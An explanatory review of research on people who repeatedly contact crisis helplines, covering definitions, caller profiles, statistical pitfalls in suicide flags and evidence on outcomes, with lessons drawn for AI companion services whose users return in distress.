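# How AI companions should handle users who repeatedly turn to them in distress

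## What counts as turning to a helpline or an AI companion repeatedly?

A crisis line, or helpline, gives immediate emotional support by phone, text or chat, usually over one or a few contacts. Crisis lines appeared in the 1950s, as telephones reached ordinary homes. The Samaritans started in Britain in 1953, and a Berlin line followed in 1956. *Preventing suicide* (2018), a World Health Organization guide to setting up crisis lines, estimated that there were over a thousand worldwide by 2018.

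Some people call helplines far more often than everyone else. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) judge that helplines have struggled for over fifty years with how to respond to these callers and have not solved the problem. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* draws together their research on callers to Australian helplines. People now also repeatedly bring their distress to AI companions, which are AI systems that they talk to for company or emotional support. The companies that run these systems have to decide what to do about a user who comes back in distress night after night, and helplines are an obvious place to look for experience.

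People who answer crisis lines are often volunteers, typically with at least 20 hours of initial training. Other lines pay mental health professionals, or paraprofessionals who have trained to a set standard but are not on a professional register. Lifeline Australia had more than 3,000 volunteers and some paid staff when Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues studied its calls for *Frequent callers to crisis helplines* (2015). In the United States, a network of more than 200 centres answers the 988 line, according to ABC News. Callers usually pay little or nothing and need not give a name. Whoever is free answers, and lines generally discourage callers from staying with one worker, because the line is always available but a particular worker may not be. Someone who calls thirty times in a month may therefore have to explain their situation to a different person each time.

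### The crisis model

The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann developed the theory behind these services in the 1940s after watching how survivors and relatives reacted to a nightclub fire in Boston, and Gerald Caplan later expanded it, as O'Reilly and Pass (2025) recount in *Crisis intervention*. For Caplan, a crisis begins when a person meets an obstacle to important life goals that they cannot, for a time, overcome with their usual ways of solving problems. According to a Columbia University outline, the theory also holds that a crisis ends on its own within four to six weeks and that help works best when the crisis is at its height. Spittal and colleagues define a crisis similarly, as a "transient state of psychological disequilibrium" that disrupts a person's usual ways of coping.

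Crisis lines are designed on the assumption that a person's inability to cope will pass on its own. The helper has to get the person through the worst of it, help them make a plan, and name another service for whatever will take longer. One contact should be enough, so most lines treat each call as complete in itself.

In practice, helplines have always been less strict than the model. Caplan's four to six weeks allow several calls within one crisis. Some lines advertise themselves to anyone with a personal problem, and Samaritans tells people in *Contact a Samaritan* that calling several times is fine. The American network has moved furthest from the single call. Since 988 launched, it has required its centres to follow up with people who report suicidal thoughts at the time of the contact or in the 24 hours before it. From 2012 until the launch, it had only recommended this (988 Lifeline,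 2025).

Even the looser version fits frequent callers poorly, because most of their problems are lasting. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024) describes people with serious chronic problems who also have acute crises. The counsellors whose calls were assessed still used the crisis model. They focused on that day's problem, often a minor one, and asked what the caller would do right after hanging up. They paid little attention to the longer term, although a plan for the evening does little for a long-standing condition.

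Some researchers take a return call as a sign that the last one helped, while others see it as inconsistent with crisis work. *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis, 2023) suggests that some of the frustration staff feel may come from the helplines' narrow mission and not from the callers. That seems right, though a line with a broader mission would still have a limited number of people to answer the phone.

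### How many calls make a frequent caller?

LifeLine International's *How to Manage and Support People Who Call/Contact Crisis Support Services Frequently* (2026), a guide for crisis services, states that there is no commonly accepted definition of frequent contact and advises each service to choose its own. In Canada, the University of Calgary's *Transforming Crisis Response for Familiar Voices* is a study of people who contact crisis lines more than 10 times a month. That threshold appears below with three others, each converted to a daily rate.

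| Source | Callers to | Threshold | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Calgary | Canadian crisis lines | more than 10 a month | 0.33 |
| Spittal and colleagues | Lifeline Australia | 20 or more a month | 0.67 |
| Mishara and Côté | the US line, now 988 | 30 or more a month | 1 |
| Samaritans | its line in the UK and Ireland | 100 calls, or 20 hours of talking, in any 30 days | 3.3 |

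(Both North American sources waver between "more than" and "or more".)

The highest threshold is ten times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. Researchers use them to select people for study, while Samaritans uses its own to decide when to restrict someone's calls. Call length determines which of Samaritans' two limits a caller reaches first. Someone whose calls average 12 minutes would reach 20 hours and 100 calls at the same time. At 20.7 minutes, the average Spittal and colleagues found for calls to Lifeline Australia, a caller would reach 20 hours after about 58 calls.

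Older research defines repeated use even more loosely. Of the 27 studies that Mishara and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no clear definition, nine included anyone who had called more than once, and only nine set a higher threshold, the lowest being eight calls a month. One study from 1976 counted people who had called 19 times in two years, which is less than once a month. Much of the research on "frequent callers" may therefore describe people who called only twice.

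The number of times a person has called also depends on what counts as a call. *Use of suicide prevention helpline services by first-time, frequent, and daily callers* (Erlangsen, Høier and colleagues, 2025) started with 526,533 calls to Denmark's national suicide prevention line. Many were redials by people who had not got through, and accounting for these left 131,621 separate calls, a quarter of the original number. On the raw count, a person who redials ten times to reach a counsellor once has already passed the Canadian threshold.

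Anonymous services also have trouble telling callers apart. Spittal and colleagues treated each phone number as one person and had to drop the 41% of calls that came from blocked numbers. In the United States, Mishara and Côté found fewer frequent callers than the network had identified, because services such as Skype route many people's calls through a single number.

### The moving window

Lifeline Australia's rule of thumb is that a frequent caller makes 20 calls a month. Counted by calendar month, this misses a person who makes 12 calls in the last week of March and 12 in the first week of April. Spittal and colleagues therefore converted the rule to a rate. Twenty calls in 30 days is 0.667 calls a day, so the threshold for a window of *d* days is 0.667 × *d*. They used windows of every length from 7 days (4.7 calls) to the full 549 days of their data (366 calls), in one-day steps. A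 person who reached the threshold in any window, starting at any point in their record, counted as a frequent caller.

A threshold of 4.7 calls in a week means five calls in practice, so someone who calls five times in one bad week and never calls again meets the definition. Among the 2,594 people who met it, total calls ranged from five to 3,259.

The longer windows add less than one might expect. Anyone who averages 4.7 calls a week over a whole number of weeks must have made at least five in one of them, so the seven-day window already counts that person. One exception is someone who makes four calls every Monday for five weeks, which adds up to 20 calls in 29 days but never more than four in any seven. Still, the rule is close to a test of whether a person has ever made five calls within a week. Someone who calls three times a week for the whole eighteen months never qualifies, despite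 making about 235 calls.

Spittal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate fluctuating patterns from continuing ones, and that some people only just reach the threshold. This matters for policy because a person who has one terrible week closely fits Caplan's idea of a crisis. A service that responds to the label "frequent caller" with a talk about overuse would give that talk to someone it exists to help.

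Monthly thresholds have a similar weakness. Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers made fewer than 30 calls the next month, in some cases because the service had limited their calls. The word "episodic" is also ambiguous. Pirkis and colleagues use it for anyone who calls between 2 and 19 times in a month, whereas LifeLine International uses it for calling that rises and falls with a person's circumstances. The second definition is more useful to a service.

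Call length helps distinguish patterns of repeated calling. In *Predicting Caller Type From a Mental Health and Well-Being Helpline*, Grigorash, O'Neill and colleagues (2018) grouped callers to Samaritans Ireland by the number of answered calls they made over almost four years, the average length of those calls and how much the length varied. One cluster held 40 people who averaged about 11,000 calls each, at roughly three minutes a call. Another held 7,895 people who averaged 89 calls of about sixteen minutes. A threshold based only on the number of calls could include members of both clusters, though they probably want different things from the helpline.

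### Frequent callers and abusive callers

Services have sometimes covered these two groups together. Older follow-up guidance from the US Lifeline, the network that became 988, has a single appendix of tips on "Frequent and Abusive Callers". The network now has separate documents, *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* and *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations*. It uses "familiar individual" to mean a person whom staff recognise from earlier contacts.

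The split exists because a person who calls to harass a worker, or for sexual gratification, wants something different from a person who calls for support, even if both call often. LifeLine International asks services to write a separate policy for abusive contacts. Samaritans, in *Why have I been restricted from calling?*, likewise separates its limits on calls and hours from its rule on threats and sexual or personal abuse, which depends on what the caller says. Irritation alone is not abuse, and people in prolonged distress are often irritable. The Australian figures largely reflect this distinction, since Spittal and colleagues removed 7,634 "unwelcome" calls before counting.

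### The same question for AI companions

An AI companion may be an app sold as a friend or partner, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT that somebody uses in that way. Helpline thresholds for frequent callers don't suit either kind. A person who opens a companion every evening has 30 conversations a month, enough to count as a frequent caller in Canada, Australia or the United States. At 40 minutes an evening, they would also reach the Samaritans limit of 20 hours. Yet companion apps are built for daily use, and their users aren't expected to make contact only once. A user also doesn't keep others waiting, as a caller does on a helpline with a fixed number of volunteers.

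The unit to count is also hard to define. One chat can stay open for weeks, or a user can start a new one every few minutes. An account usually identifies a person better than a phone number does, so a company could count days or hours of use fairly well. For a user in distress, counting the conversations in which the distress comes up is more useful, but the company still couldn't tell from that count what kind of problem there is, if any.

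Frequent use refers only to the number of contacts. Dependence is reliance on one source of support that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or parts of daily life. In a repeated crisis conversation, a user returns with distress or suicidal thoughts they have raised before. Any of these can occur without the others. Someone who chats to a companion every night about work and then goes out with friends uses it frequently but shows no sign of dependence. Someone who talks to it twice a week but has given up a therapist and most of their friends in its favour may well be dependent. A person who comes back three times a year, suicidal each time, falls far below every threshold in the table, but is the user a company most needs to notice.

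Helpline evidence supports treating frequent contact and crisis separately. Pirkis and colleagues surveyed 69 people who had called Lifeline Australia 20 or more times in the past month and asked what had prompted their latest call. Respondents could give several reasons. 86% said that they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, and 39% said that they were in an immediate crisis. So frequent calling alone doesn't show whether someone is in crisis. The 39% may be too low, since people in the worst state are probably less inclined to answer a survey at the end of a call.

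Dependence is harder to establish. From longer interviews with 19 of the 69, the researchers described "addicted" callers, who ring out of habit and cannot resist the urge, alongside people seeking support under constant stress and people reacting to a particular event. So only some very frequent callers fit a description of dependence. It is even less certain that calling helplines crowds out other support. In a separate sample of general practice patients with depressive symptoms, the 16 who used helplines at least weekly were also more likely to use psychologists, psychiatrists and emergency departments. That group is too small to settle much, and the finding covers only health services, not support from friends or family.

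A company can use its logs to see how often a user turns to the companion, and it can learn about a present crisis by having the companion ask directly. To recognise dependence, it would have to know what the rest of the user's life is like, but a chat log contains only what the user has chosen to mention.

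## Who calls crisis lines again and again, and why?

Most research on frequent callers comes from Australia. In the largest study, Spittal and colleagues used Lifeline Australia's records of all 850,344 calls between December 2011 and May 2013. They removed calls from blocked numbers, calls of under a minute and several kinds of non-crisis call, which left 411,725 calls from 98,174 people. They defined frequent callers as people who called at a rate of 20 times in 30 days over any period of at least a week. These callers were 2.6% of the people and made 60.1% of the calls.

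### A small group makes most of the calls

The 2,594 frequent callers made 247,547 calls over the eighteen months, an average of 95.4 each. The other 95,580 people made 164,178 calls, or about 1.7 each, and 75,362 of them called only once. The number of calls varied widely among frequent callers, with a standard deviation of 211.6, more than double the average. A few people with very many calls raised the average, and most frequent callers probably made well under 95.

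Mishara and Côté report that 185 callers each phoned the US national network 30 or more times in October 2020. These callers made 11,255 calls, which is about 61 each, or two a day. They were 0.2% of callers but made 7% of calls. Because some people share phone numbers, the true number of people who called this often may be lower than 185.

The 7% and 60% figures are a poor basis for comparing the two countries because they count frequent callers differently. The US figure uses a higher threshold and covers a single month. The Australian figure covers eighteen months and includes every call from anyone who reached the threshold in a single week.

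The Australian data have other limits. Nobody knows whether people who hide their number call more or less often than others. Treating each number as one person also splits someone who calls from a mobile and a landline into two less frequent callers, and it can merge housemates who share a phone into one frequent caller with all of their problems.

### The profile in Lifeline's records

Frequent callers were more likely than other callers never to have married. They were also slightly more likely to be men, although 61% of them were women. The odds of being a frequent caller rose with age and peaked between 55 and 64. Frequent callers differed much more from other callers in the safety issues that Lifeline's workers noted during calls.

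| Safety issue noted on any call | Frequent callers | Other callers | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.5% | 20.0% | 11.9 |
| Suicide | 75.4% | 20.6% | 4.6 |
| Domestic violence | 29.1% | 4.3% | 4.5 |
| Child protection | 9.2% | 1.1% | 4.1 |
| Crime | 22.0% | 2.4% | 3.3 |
| Self-harm | 9.9% | 0.9% | 1.9 |

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For suicide, the odds are about 3.1 among frequent callers and 0.26 among the rest, a ratio of roughly 12. Spittal and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, marital status, call length and the other safety issues, which reduced the ratio to 4.6. This analysis left out 55% of people, mostly because Lifeline had no age or marital status for them. Two repeat analyses that included nearly everyone gave ratios of 4.9 and 5.3.

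Spittal and colleagues concluded that some helpline staff underestimate what frequent callers need by thinking of them as lonely people who want general support and are not in crisis. This conclusion is probably right, but the odds ratios support it less strongly than they appear to.

### Why more calls mean more suicide flags

Lifeline's workers assessed safety on each call. Spittal and colleagues wanted to describe callers, so they counted a person as suicidal if a worker had flagged suicide on any of that person's calls during the eighteen months. This gave someone who called 95 times 95 chances to be flagged, compared with one chance for someone who called once.

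Suppose that every call has a 5% chance of a suicide flag, whoever makes it. The chance that someone has at least one flag after *n* calls is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% after one call, 23% after five, 64% after twenty and over 99% after 95. Frequent callers would look far more suicidal than one-time callers even if their calls were alike.

The 5% is invented, but the same arithmetic comes close to the real figures. If about 13% of calls led to a flag, roughly a fifth of the less frequent callers would have one, as in the table. Three-quarters of people who made ten calls would also have one, and frequent callers averaged 95 calls. The gap between 20.6% and 75.4% could therefore arise even if frequent callers were no more suicidal on a given day. This calculation is crude because it treats each call as independent. Some people are never suicidal however often they call, so flags accumulate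 more slowly than it assumes, and part of the gap may well be real.

Statistical adjustment can't solve the problem. Spittal and colleagues could not hold the number of calls constant, because that number defines a frequent caller. The figures for mental health and domestic violence have the same weakness. The effect appears even in the records of age, which workers had noted for all but four of the frequent callers but for only 56% of the others. Everyone has an age, so the gap arose because workers had more calls in which to ask frequent callers for theirs.

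Mishara and colleagues reviewed only studies of people who called eight or more times a month, and judged that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers. This is a more modest conclusion than the Australian odds ratios suggest. They could not combine the results into one estimate because each study had measured different things. Citing Spittal and colleagues, they also mention that the risk may be twice as high, but that possibility rests on the cumulative flags. In an earlier review, Pirkis and colleagues found that suicidality was mostly unrelated to how often people called, though many of the studies they covered counted anyone who had called more than once as a frequent caller.

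A fairer test looks only at the first contact, when everyone has had one chance to be flagged. Richards, Eyles and colleagues (2025) did this in *Factors associated with repeat contact with an out-of-hours mental health crisis service*, a study of 504 people who used a service in Bath, England, most of them by phone at first. Half made contact again, not counting planned follow-ups. People who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm the first time had 2.6 times the odds of returning (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.9) compared with the 61 people who had no recorded symptoms, only a third of whom came back. The difference is smaller when they are compared with everybody else, as 57% of them returned and 49% of the rest did.

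Companies that monitor AI companions can make the same mistake. If a company scans every conversation for suicidal thoughts and its software flags 5% of harmless ones, a user has a 64% chance of at least one flag after twenty harmless conversations. If the company labels an account "at risk" after any flag, its most frequent users will appear to be its most suicidal, and it may conclude that heavy use is dangerous. The company could avoid most of this error by comparing users' first conversations, or the share of each user's conversations that were flagged.

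The cumulative record is still useful when caring for an individual caller. For three in four frequent callers, a Lifeline worker had at some point been concerned about suicide. Recognising a caller's voice therefore gives a worker no reason to assume that the caller is safe tonight.

### People who return to text services

In *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied Open Up, a free text counseling service in Hong Kong for people aged 11 to 35. They followed 26,910 users for a year from each person's first contact, and 34.5% came back at least once. They cite a similar figure, 36.2%, for Crisis Text Line in the United States. Among the Lifeline callers in Australia, 23.2% rang more than once.

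Xu and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group returning users, rather than setting a threshold for frequent use. They described each user by the number of contacts, the number of days with a contact, and the time between the first and last contact. The algorithm started with every user as a separate group and kept merging the most similar groups. The researchers stopped the merging when the remaining groups were furthest apart, which left three groups.

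| Pattern of use | People | Median contacts in a year | Share of all sessions | High or crisis suicide risk at first session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 17,624 | 1 | 24% | 6% |
| Episodic | 6,002 | 2 | 28% | 8% |
| Intermittent | 3,214 | 3 | 34% | 9% |
| Persistent-intensive | 70 | 115 | 14% | 17% |

Episodic users mostly came back within days or weeks of their first contact and then stopped. Intermittent users returned a few times over many months, and Xu and colleagues suggest that recurring pressures such as study, work and money brought them back. The 70 persistent-intensive users made contact nearly every week for the whole year. At their first session, 70% of them talked about mental disorders or emotional problems, compared with about half of the other returning users. They were also more likely to mention medical problems and trouble in their relationships with other people.

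These 70 people were 0.3% of users but took up about a seventh of all sessions, so use of the text service was concentrated too. The intermittent users together took up more than twice as many sessions as these 70 did. A service that watches only for intensive use would miss most of its returning users. It might also miss some of the heaviest users, because 115 contacts in a year averages just under 10 a month, and even the Canadian threshold is more than 10.

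Xu and colleagues compared risk at the first session only, so later contacts could not add flags. At that session, 8.0% of all returning users were at high or crisis risk, compared with 6.1% of one-time users. The odds ratio is about 1.3, far below the 4.6 from Lifeline. The two services measured risk differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that returning users are only a little more at risk when they first make contact. The 17% rate among persistent-intensive users is more worrying, although it represents just 12 people.

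The flag problem can also occur, to a lesser degree, within a single conversation. Open Up's software searched messages for keywords linked to suicide risk and added up a score, which counsellors could correct. Persistent-intensive users exchanged an average of 58 messages in their first session, compared with 38 for one-time users, so the software had more text to search for keywords. Any AI company that scores whole conversations would have the same problem, since some conversations run for weeks.

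How people connected to the service also affected who appeared to be a heavy user. Only 39% of persistent-intensive users came through the web portal, compared with 86% of one-time users. The rest used a social media account, a messaging app or a phone number. Xu and colleagues think that people who wanted long-term support may have minded less about revealing an account. The difference could also come from how the service identified people. It recognised web users by their IP addresses, which change, so one person who used the portal every day could look like several occasional users.

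### The reasons callers give

Call records contain little information about why people call, so Pirkis and colleagues drew on a survey of callers. *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, Middleton's doctoral thesis (2017), describes the survey in full. During 54 shifts at two Lifeline centres in Sydney, workers invited callers to answer six questions at the end of a call. Pirkis and colleagues report that 317 callers took part, while Middleton reports 315. Five could not remember how often they had called in the past month. The table groups the other 310 by the number of calls they reported. Respondents could choose more than one reason for calling.

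| | Called once | Called 2–19 times | Called 20 or more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 79 | 162 | 69 |
| Lived alone | 38% | 57% | 61% |
| Unable to work because of sickness or disability | 19% | 35% | 55% |
| *Reasons for this call* | | | |
| In an immediate crisis | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Nervous, anxious or depressed | 67% | 65% | 70% |
| Nobody else to talk to | 62% | 75% | 59% |
| Regularly calls to talk about feelings | 24% | 63% | 86% |

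Most reasons for calling were about equally common in all three groups. Only regular calling to talk about feelings clearly distinguished frequent callers, with an adjusted odds ratio of 6.8. This result is less informative than it seems, because the survey statement began "I regularly call Lifeline", so anyone who agreed with it had more or less reported calling often.

Frequent callers were much more likely than one-time callers to live alone, but they were no more likely to say they called because they had nobody else to talk to. People in the middle group gave that reason most often. The clearest difference in circumstances was in the ability to work, as more than half of the frequent callers were too ill or disabled to do so.

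The survey is a weak guide to how many callers were in crisis. Workers did not invite anyone they judged to be in immediate crisis, verbally abusive or in an unstable mental state. Together with exclusions for age, language and intoxication, this ruled out 42% of the people they screened. The true shares in crisis were probably higher in every group, and they may not have been so similar. The survey also can't show how common frequent callers are. Someone who rings every day is much more likely to be on the line during a given shift than someone who rings once, which helps explain why frequent callers made up 22% of respondents.

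The longer interviews with 19 of the frequent callers lasted 38 minutes on average. Most of the 19 had been calling frequently for over two years. Pirkis and colleagues used these callers' accounts to distinguish three types: "addicted" callers, support-seeking callers and callers who react to a particular event.

Middleton, writing about the same interviews, uses "dependent" instead of "addicted" and treats the three types as patterns of calling rather than kinds of people. That seems the better reading, because a person can move from one to another. One young man first called Lifeline when he had suicidal thoughts for the first time. At first he called about once a month, but five years later he was calling three to five times a day and felt that "I can't get better without calling them". A service that had classified him after his first call would have been wrong about him later. Nineteen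 volunteers are too few to show how common each pattern is, and Mishara and colleagues think the three types need testing in larger samples.

Middleton explains frequent calling as a cycle. People call about a problem that doesn't go away, such as trauma, mental illness or having no one to talk to. The worker listens, and the caller feels better for a while. When the problem returns, the caller rings again because ringing helped last time. One man aged 65 or over had called about the same problem fifty years earlier. A woman said her friends got busy, but Lifeline was happy to talk even if she rang back several times in a day.

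The interviewees had four things in common that encouraged them to keep calling: the support they got from each call, their isolation, their anonymity, and the freedom to call as often as they liked. Pirkis and colleagues therefore attribute the repeated calls partly to the way helplines work, and they propose a different service with a dedicated worker and agreed calling times. AI companions may encourage repeated contact more strongly than helplines do, since a user never has to wait for someone to pick up.

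### Frequent callers already use other services

Helplines often respond to lasting problems by suggesting another service. Pirkis and colleagues looked at whether frequent callers lacked such services, using surveys of the general practice patients mentioned earlier. The 789 patients, from 30 practices in the state of Victoria, were surveyed every three months for a year. Of the 713 who answered the question about helplines, 16 called one at least weekly.

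These 16 people used psychologists, psychiatrists and emergency departments more, and were more likely to see more than one general practitioner. They were also less satisfied with their access to health services and more likely to have a chronic disease. Many had trouble managing on their income, lived alone or had no one to confide in.

The 16 frequent callers were also more likely than the other patients to report suicidal thoughts. Every patient received the same questionnaire at the same intervals, so frequent callers had no extra chances to report such thoughts. But most of the other patients had not used a helpline at all, so the comparison can't show whether frequent callers are more suicidal than other callers. The 16 also tended to be young, between 18 and 34. Frequent calling to Lifeline peaked at ages 55 to 64, so age seems to be a poor guide to who will become a frequent caller.

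A national survey of 8,841 Australian adults found a similar pattern of service use. Ninety had used telephone counselling in the past year, just over half of them more than once. Repeat callers were more likely than one-time callers to see general practitioners and allied health professionals about their mental health. They were also more likely to be unemployed and to have an anxiety disorder.

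In the Sydney survey, only 13% of frequent callers said they had rung Lifeline because their usual health professional was unavailable. More of them, 19%, said a health professional had suggested calling. Advising these callers to seek professional help sends some of them back to the person who suggested the helpline. Mishara and Côté add that other services often reject frequent callers whom US crisis lines refer to them.

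## Does repeated calling help the people who call?

People who call crisis lines tend to feel better by the end of the call, and many still do a week or two later. There is much less evidence about frequent callers. Mishara and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on reducing the number of calls and had rarely investigated whether the callers' symptoms, suicide risk or problems improved. In 2024, Mishara and Côté presented three studies of frequent callers to the US line that partly fill this gap. They saw little change in most callers, though the two studies that compared calls over time covered only a month.

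### What is known about callers in general

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nine covered phone lines and seven covered text-based services. The studies consistently found less distress and suicidal feeling after contact with a counsellor. The exception was a moderated forum where users wrote to each other. Of those surveyed, 35% felt better afterwards, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. Most of the studies were observational and measured only short-term effects. Samaritans reports similar results for its own helpline, with distress lower at the end of a call than at the start, and still below the starting level a week later.

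In a study of eight US crisis centres, published in 2007, counsellors questioned callers near the start of the call and again at the end (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005, *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II*). Independent interviewers then rang those who agreed, usually within two or three weeks. Among 1,617 callers whom staff did not consider suicidal, confusion, anxiety, depression and hopelessness all fell during the call and further by the follow-up. However, staff had missed some suicidal callers, and nearly 12% of the people reached at follow-up had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since (*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, 2007).

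The other 1,085 callers were suicidal when they called. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports that they became less suicidal during the call, and that their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the following weeks. Their intent to die fell during the call but did not fall further afterwards. Of the 380 whom interviewers reached for follow-up, 43% had thought about suicide again since the call and 2.9% had attempted it.

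These results don't apply to frequent callers, because the researchers excluded them. They are also weaker evidence of benefit than they look. The study had no control group, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so they might have improved anyway. Crisis theory predicts that most would recover within weeks without help. That recovery is too slow to explain a fall in distress within one call, but callers may have reported less distress than they felt out of kindness to the counsellor who had just spent time with them. Half of the non-suicidal callers and 65% of the suicidal ones were also lost to follow-up, and the suicidal callers who remained had been at lower risk to begin with.

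Most research on crisis lines has similar problems. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared calling with not calling. One tested extra training for counsellors, and the other compared programmes for the relatives and friends of suicidal men.

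Comparing callers with people who don't call is no substitute for a trial, because callers may already be at higher risk. In Hong Kong, older people who used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. Hoffberg and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the helpline reached people at high risk rather than that it harmed them.

More recent figures look better but have their own selection problem. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from ending their lives. But counsellors chose which callers to invite and left out anyone who needed emergency services. In an earlier automated survey of the same network's chat users,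 only two-thirds of those who were suicidal found the conversation helpful.

Suicidal thoughts had returned in 41% of the 437 people. The figure was 50% among those already seeing a mental health professional and 33% among the rest. Gould and colleagues suggest that people in treatment have more lasting problems, which is a more plausible explanation than treatment bringing the thoughts back. People who call a helpline every day may also have more lasting problems.

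Calls often produce no visible change, whoever makes them, even when callers improve on average. In a Quebec study that Hoffberg and colleagues describe, researchers rated how close callers were to acting on suicidal thoughts at the start and end of 1,206 calls. The average rating fell significantly, but individual ratings stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 8%.

### Three studies of frequent callers

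Mishara and Côté studied people who called the US line about once a day or more. In Study 1, they examined the first and last calls that each of 105 callers made in a month. They compared the first two minutes of each call with the last two, and each caller's first call of the month with their last.

Fewer callers were apprehensive at the end of a call than at the beginning, and this was the only significant change. Callers' reasons for ringing, emotions and reactions did not differ significantly between their first and last calls of the month.

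A month is a short time to expect change in problems that have often lasted for years. The first call of the month was not the person's first call to the line, so any early benefit would have come before the study began. The 105 callers each made at least 30 calls, or at least 3,150 in total, so Study 1 covered at most 7% of their calls. The study gives no sign that callers were getting worse, either.

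Study 2 surveyed callers after a call. Only 36 of the 113 responses came from frequent callers, and just 17 people gave them. Mishara and Côté do not state which group their percentages describe. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 36, which is true of only about a third of whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, so the figures below are very probably the frequent callers' answers.

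| As a result of the call... | Disagreed | Somewhat agreed | Completely agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel better, more calm or relaxed | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| I have more control over my suicidal thoughts | 47% | 31% | 22% |

On the same reading, frequent callers indicated in 42% of their responses that they did not feel more able to cope, and in 36% that they did not feel heard, understood and respected.

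These are percentages of responses, so a person who answered the survey five times counts five times. The 47% may also include people who had no suicidal thoughts that day and so had none to control. Still, in 64% of responses, callers agreed at least to some extent that the call had made them feel better. That is close to the two-thirds of suicidal chat users who found their conversation helpful, although the questions differed. Frequent callers seem to get more from a call than Study 1 could detect by comparing the call's first and last minutes.

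Study 3 covered more of each person's calls. Mishara and Côté picked 24 frequent callers at random and assessed every call longer than three minutes that each person made in a month, or a sample of 20 if there were more. They assessed 318 calls in total. Three of the 24 people improved markedly and 15 (63%) showed no noticeable change. The presentation does not include results for the other six.

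Three out of 24 is 12.5%, but with so few people the true share could be from about 3% to 32%. There is also no comparison group. People who qualify by calling often in one month may have been having an unusually bad month, and some would improve afterwards whatever the helpline did. But marked improvement within a month is a lot to expect of people with long-standing problems.

Many of the conversations were difficult. Some callers talked without pause, wandered from the subject or were hard to follow, and some were irritable or aggressive. Half of the callers rejected every suggestion counsellors made. Even so, 19 of the 24 appreciated at least some of their calls.

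### What the counsellors did

Counsellors in Study 1 dealt mostly with callers' situations rather than their feelings. They explored the problem in 85% of calls and were highly respectful in 79%. But they expressed no empathy in 47% of calls, and did so only once in another 20%. Only 8% of calls, about 17 of the 210, received the top rating for empathy. When callers in the 2007 study said what had helped them, they most often mentioned a helper who listened and let them talk.

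Mishara and Côté also looked for counsellor behaviours that went with better endings:

- Callers seemed more resourceful by the end when counsellors validated their emotions, asked what resources they had, and told them what to do.
- They were less confused when counsellors asked about their resources and ways of coping and suggested solutions.
- They were more likely to say thank you when counsellors gave moral support and invited them to call back if needed.
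- In the Study 2 survey, callers felt better after calls in which the counsellor gave moral support and talked about their own experiences.

Eleven of the 24 people in Study 3 appreciated calls in which the counsellor seemed sincerely interested and talked enthusiastically about whatever the caller wanted to discuss.

Counsellors may not have caused these better endings. It's easier to be warm towards someone who is calm and to suggest solutions to someone who is willing to hear them. That could explain why advice was associated with better endings in Study 1, even though half of the callers in Study 3 rejected all the advice they were given. Mishara and Côté think empathetic calls help more, but they found too few such calls to confirm this statistically.

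Evidence from callers in general makes a causal effect more plausible. In a trial that Hoffberg and colleagues describe, centres in the US network received suicide intervention training at staggered times, and researchers listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end, and they also seemed less overwhelmed and more hopeful. Trained counsellors were more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying. So what counsellors do can change how a call ends, though the trial did not test this for frequent callers or follow anyone after the call.

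Gould's interviews are consistent with this. Suicidal thoughts returned less often in callers who felt more connected to their counsellor. Callers who were referred to mental health services did no better on any outcome than callers who were not. Differences between the callers could explain both results, but the results give little support to the idea that a referral is the most useful part of a call.

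### Scripted replies

People who use crisis text services make a related complaint. LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts (*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, 2026). Twenty-six had texted a crisis service, at least 15 of them more than three times. They liked being able to text in private and think before answering, but disliked replies that seemed scripted or could have gone to anyone.

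One participant, Ray, had contacted a service several times and always received the same breathing exercise. He told a counsellor that breathing exercises didn't help much and asked to skip them, but the counsellor sent the exercise anyway. Another, Bernadette, wanted a response to the details of what she had written and felt that the counsellor hadn't fully read it. Phoebe compared the service to a customer service chatbot, although a person was replying.

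Scripts probably suit first-time users better than returning ones. Someone in crisis for the first time may not notice that a reassuring sentence is standard, but Phoebe had talked to enough counsellors to know roughly what each would ask next. A question that shows concern at first can seem like a formality after ten nights of hearing it. An AI companion that gives the same crisis message whenever a user mentions suicide would soon have this problem.

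LaForge and colleagues cite analyses of crisis text conversations in which users were more satisfied when counsellors spent less time building rapport and exploring the problem, and more on goals and next steps. They suggest that good counsellors build rapport quickly by responding closely to what the person has written. Ray's counsellor moved on to coping steps without building rapport in this way.

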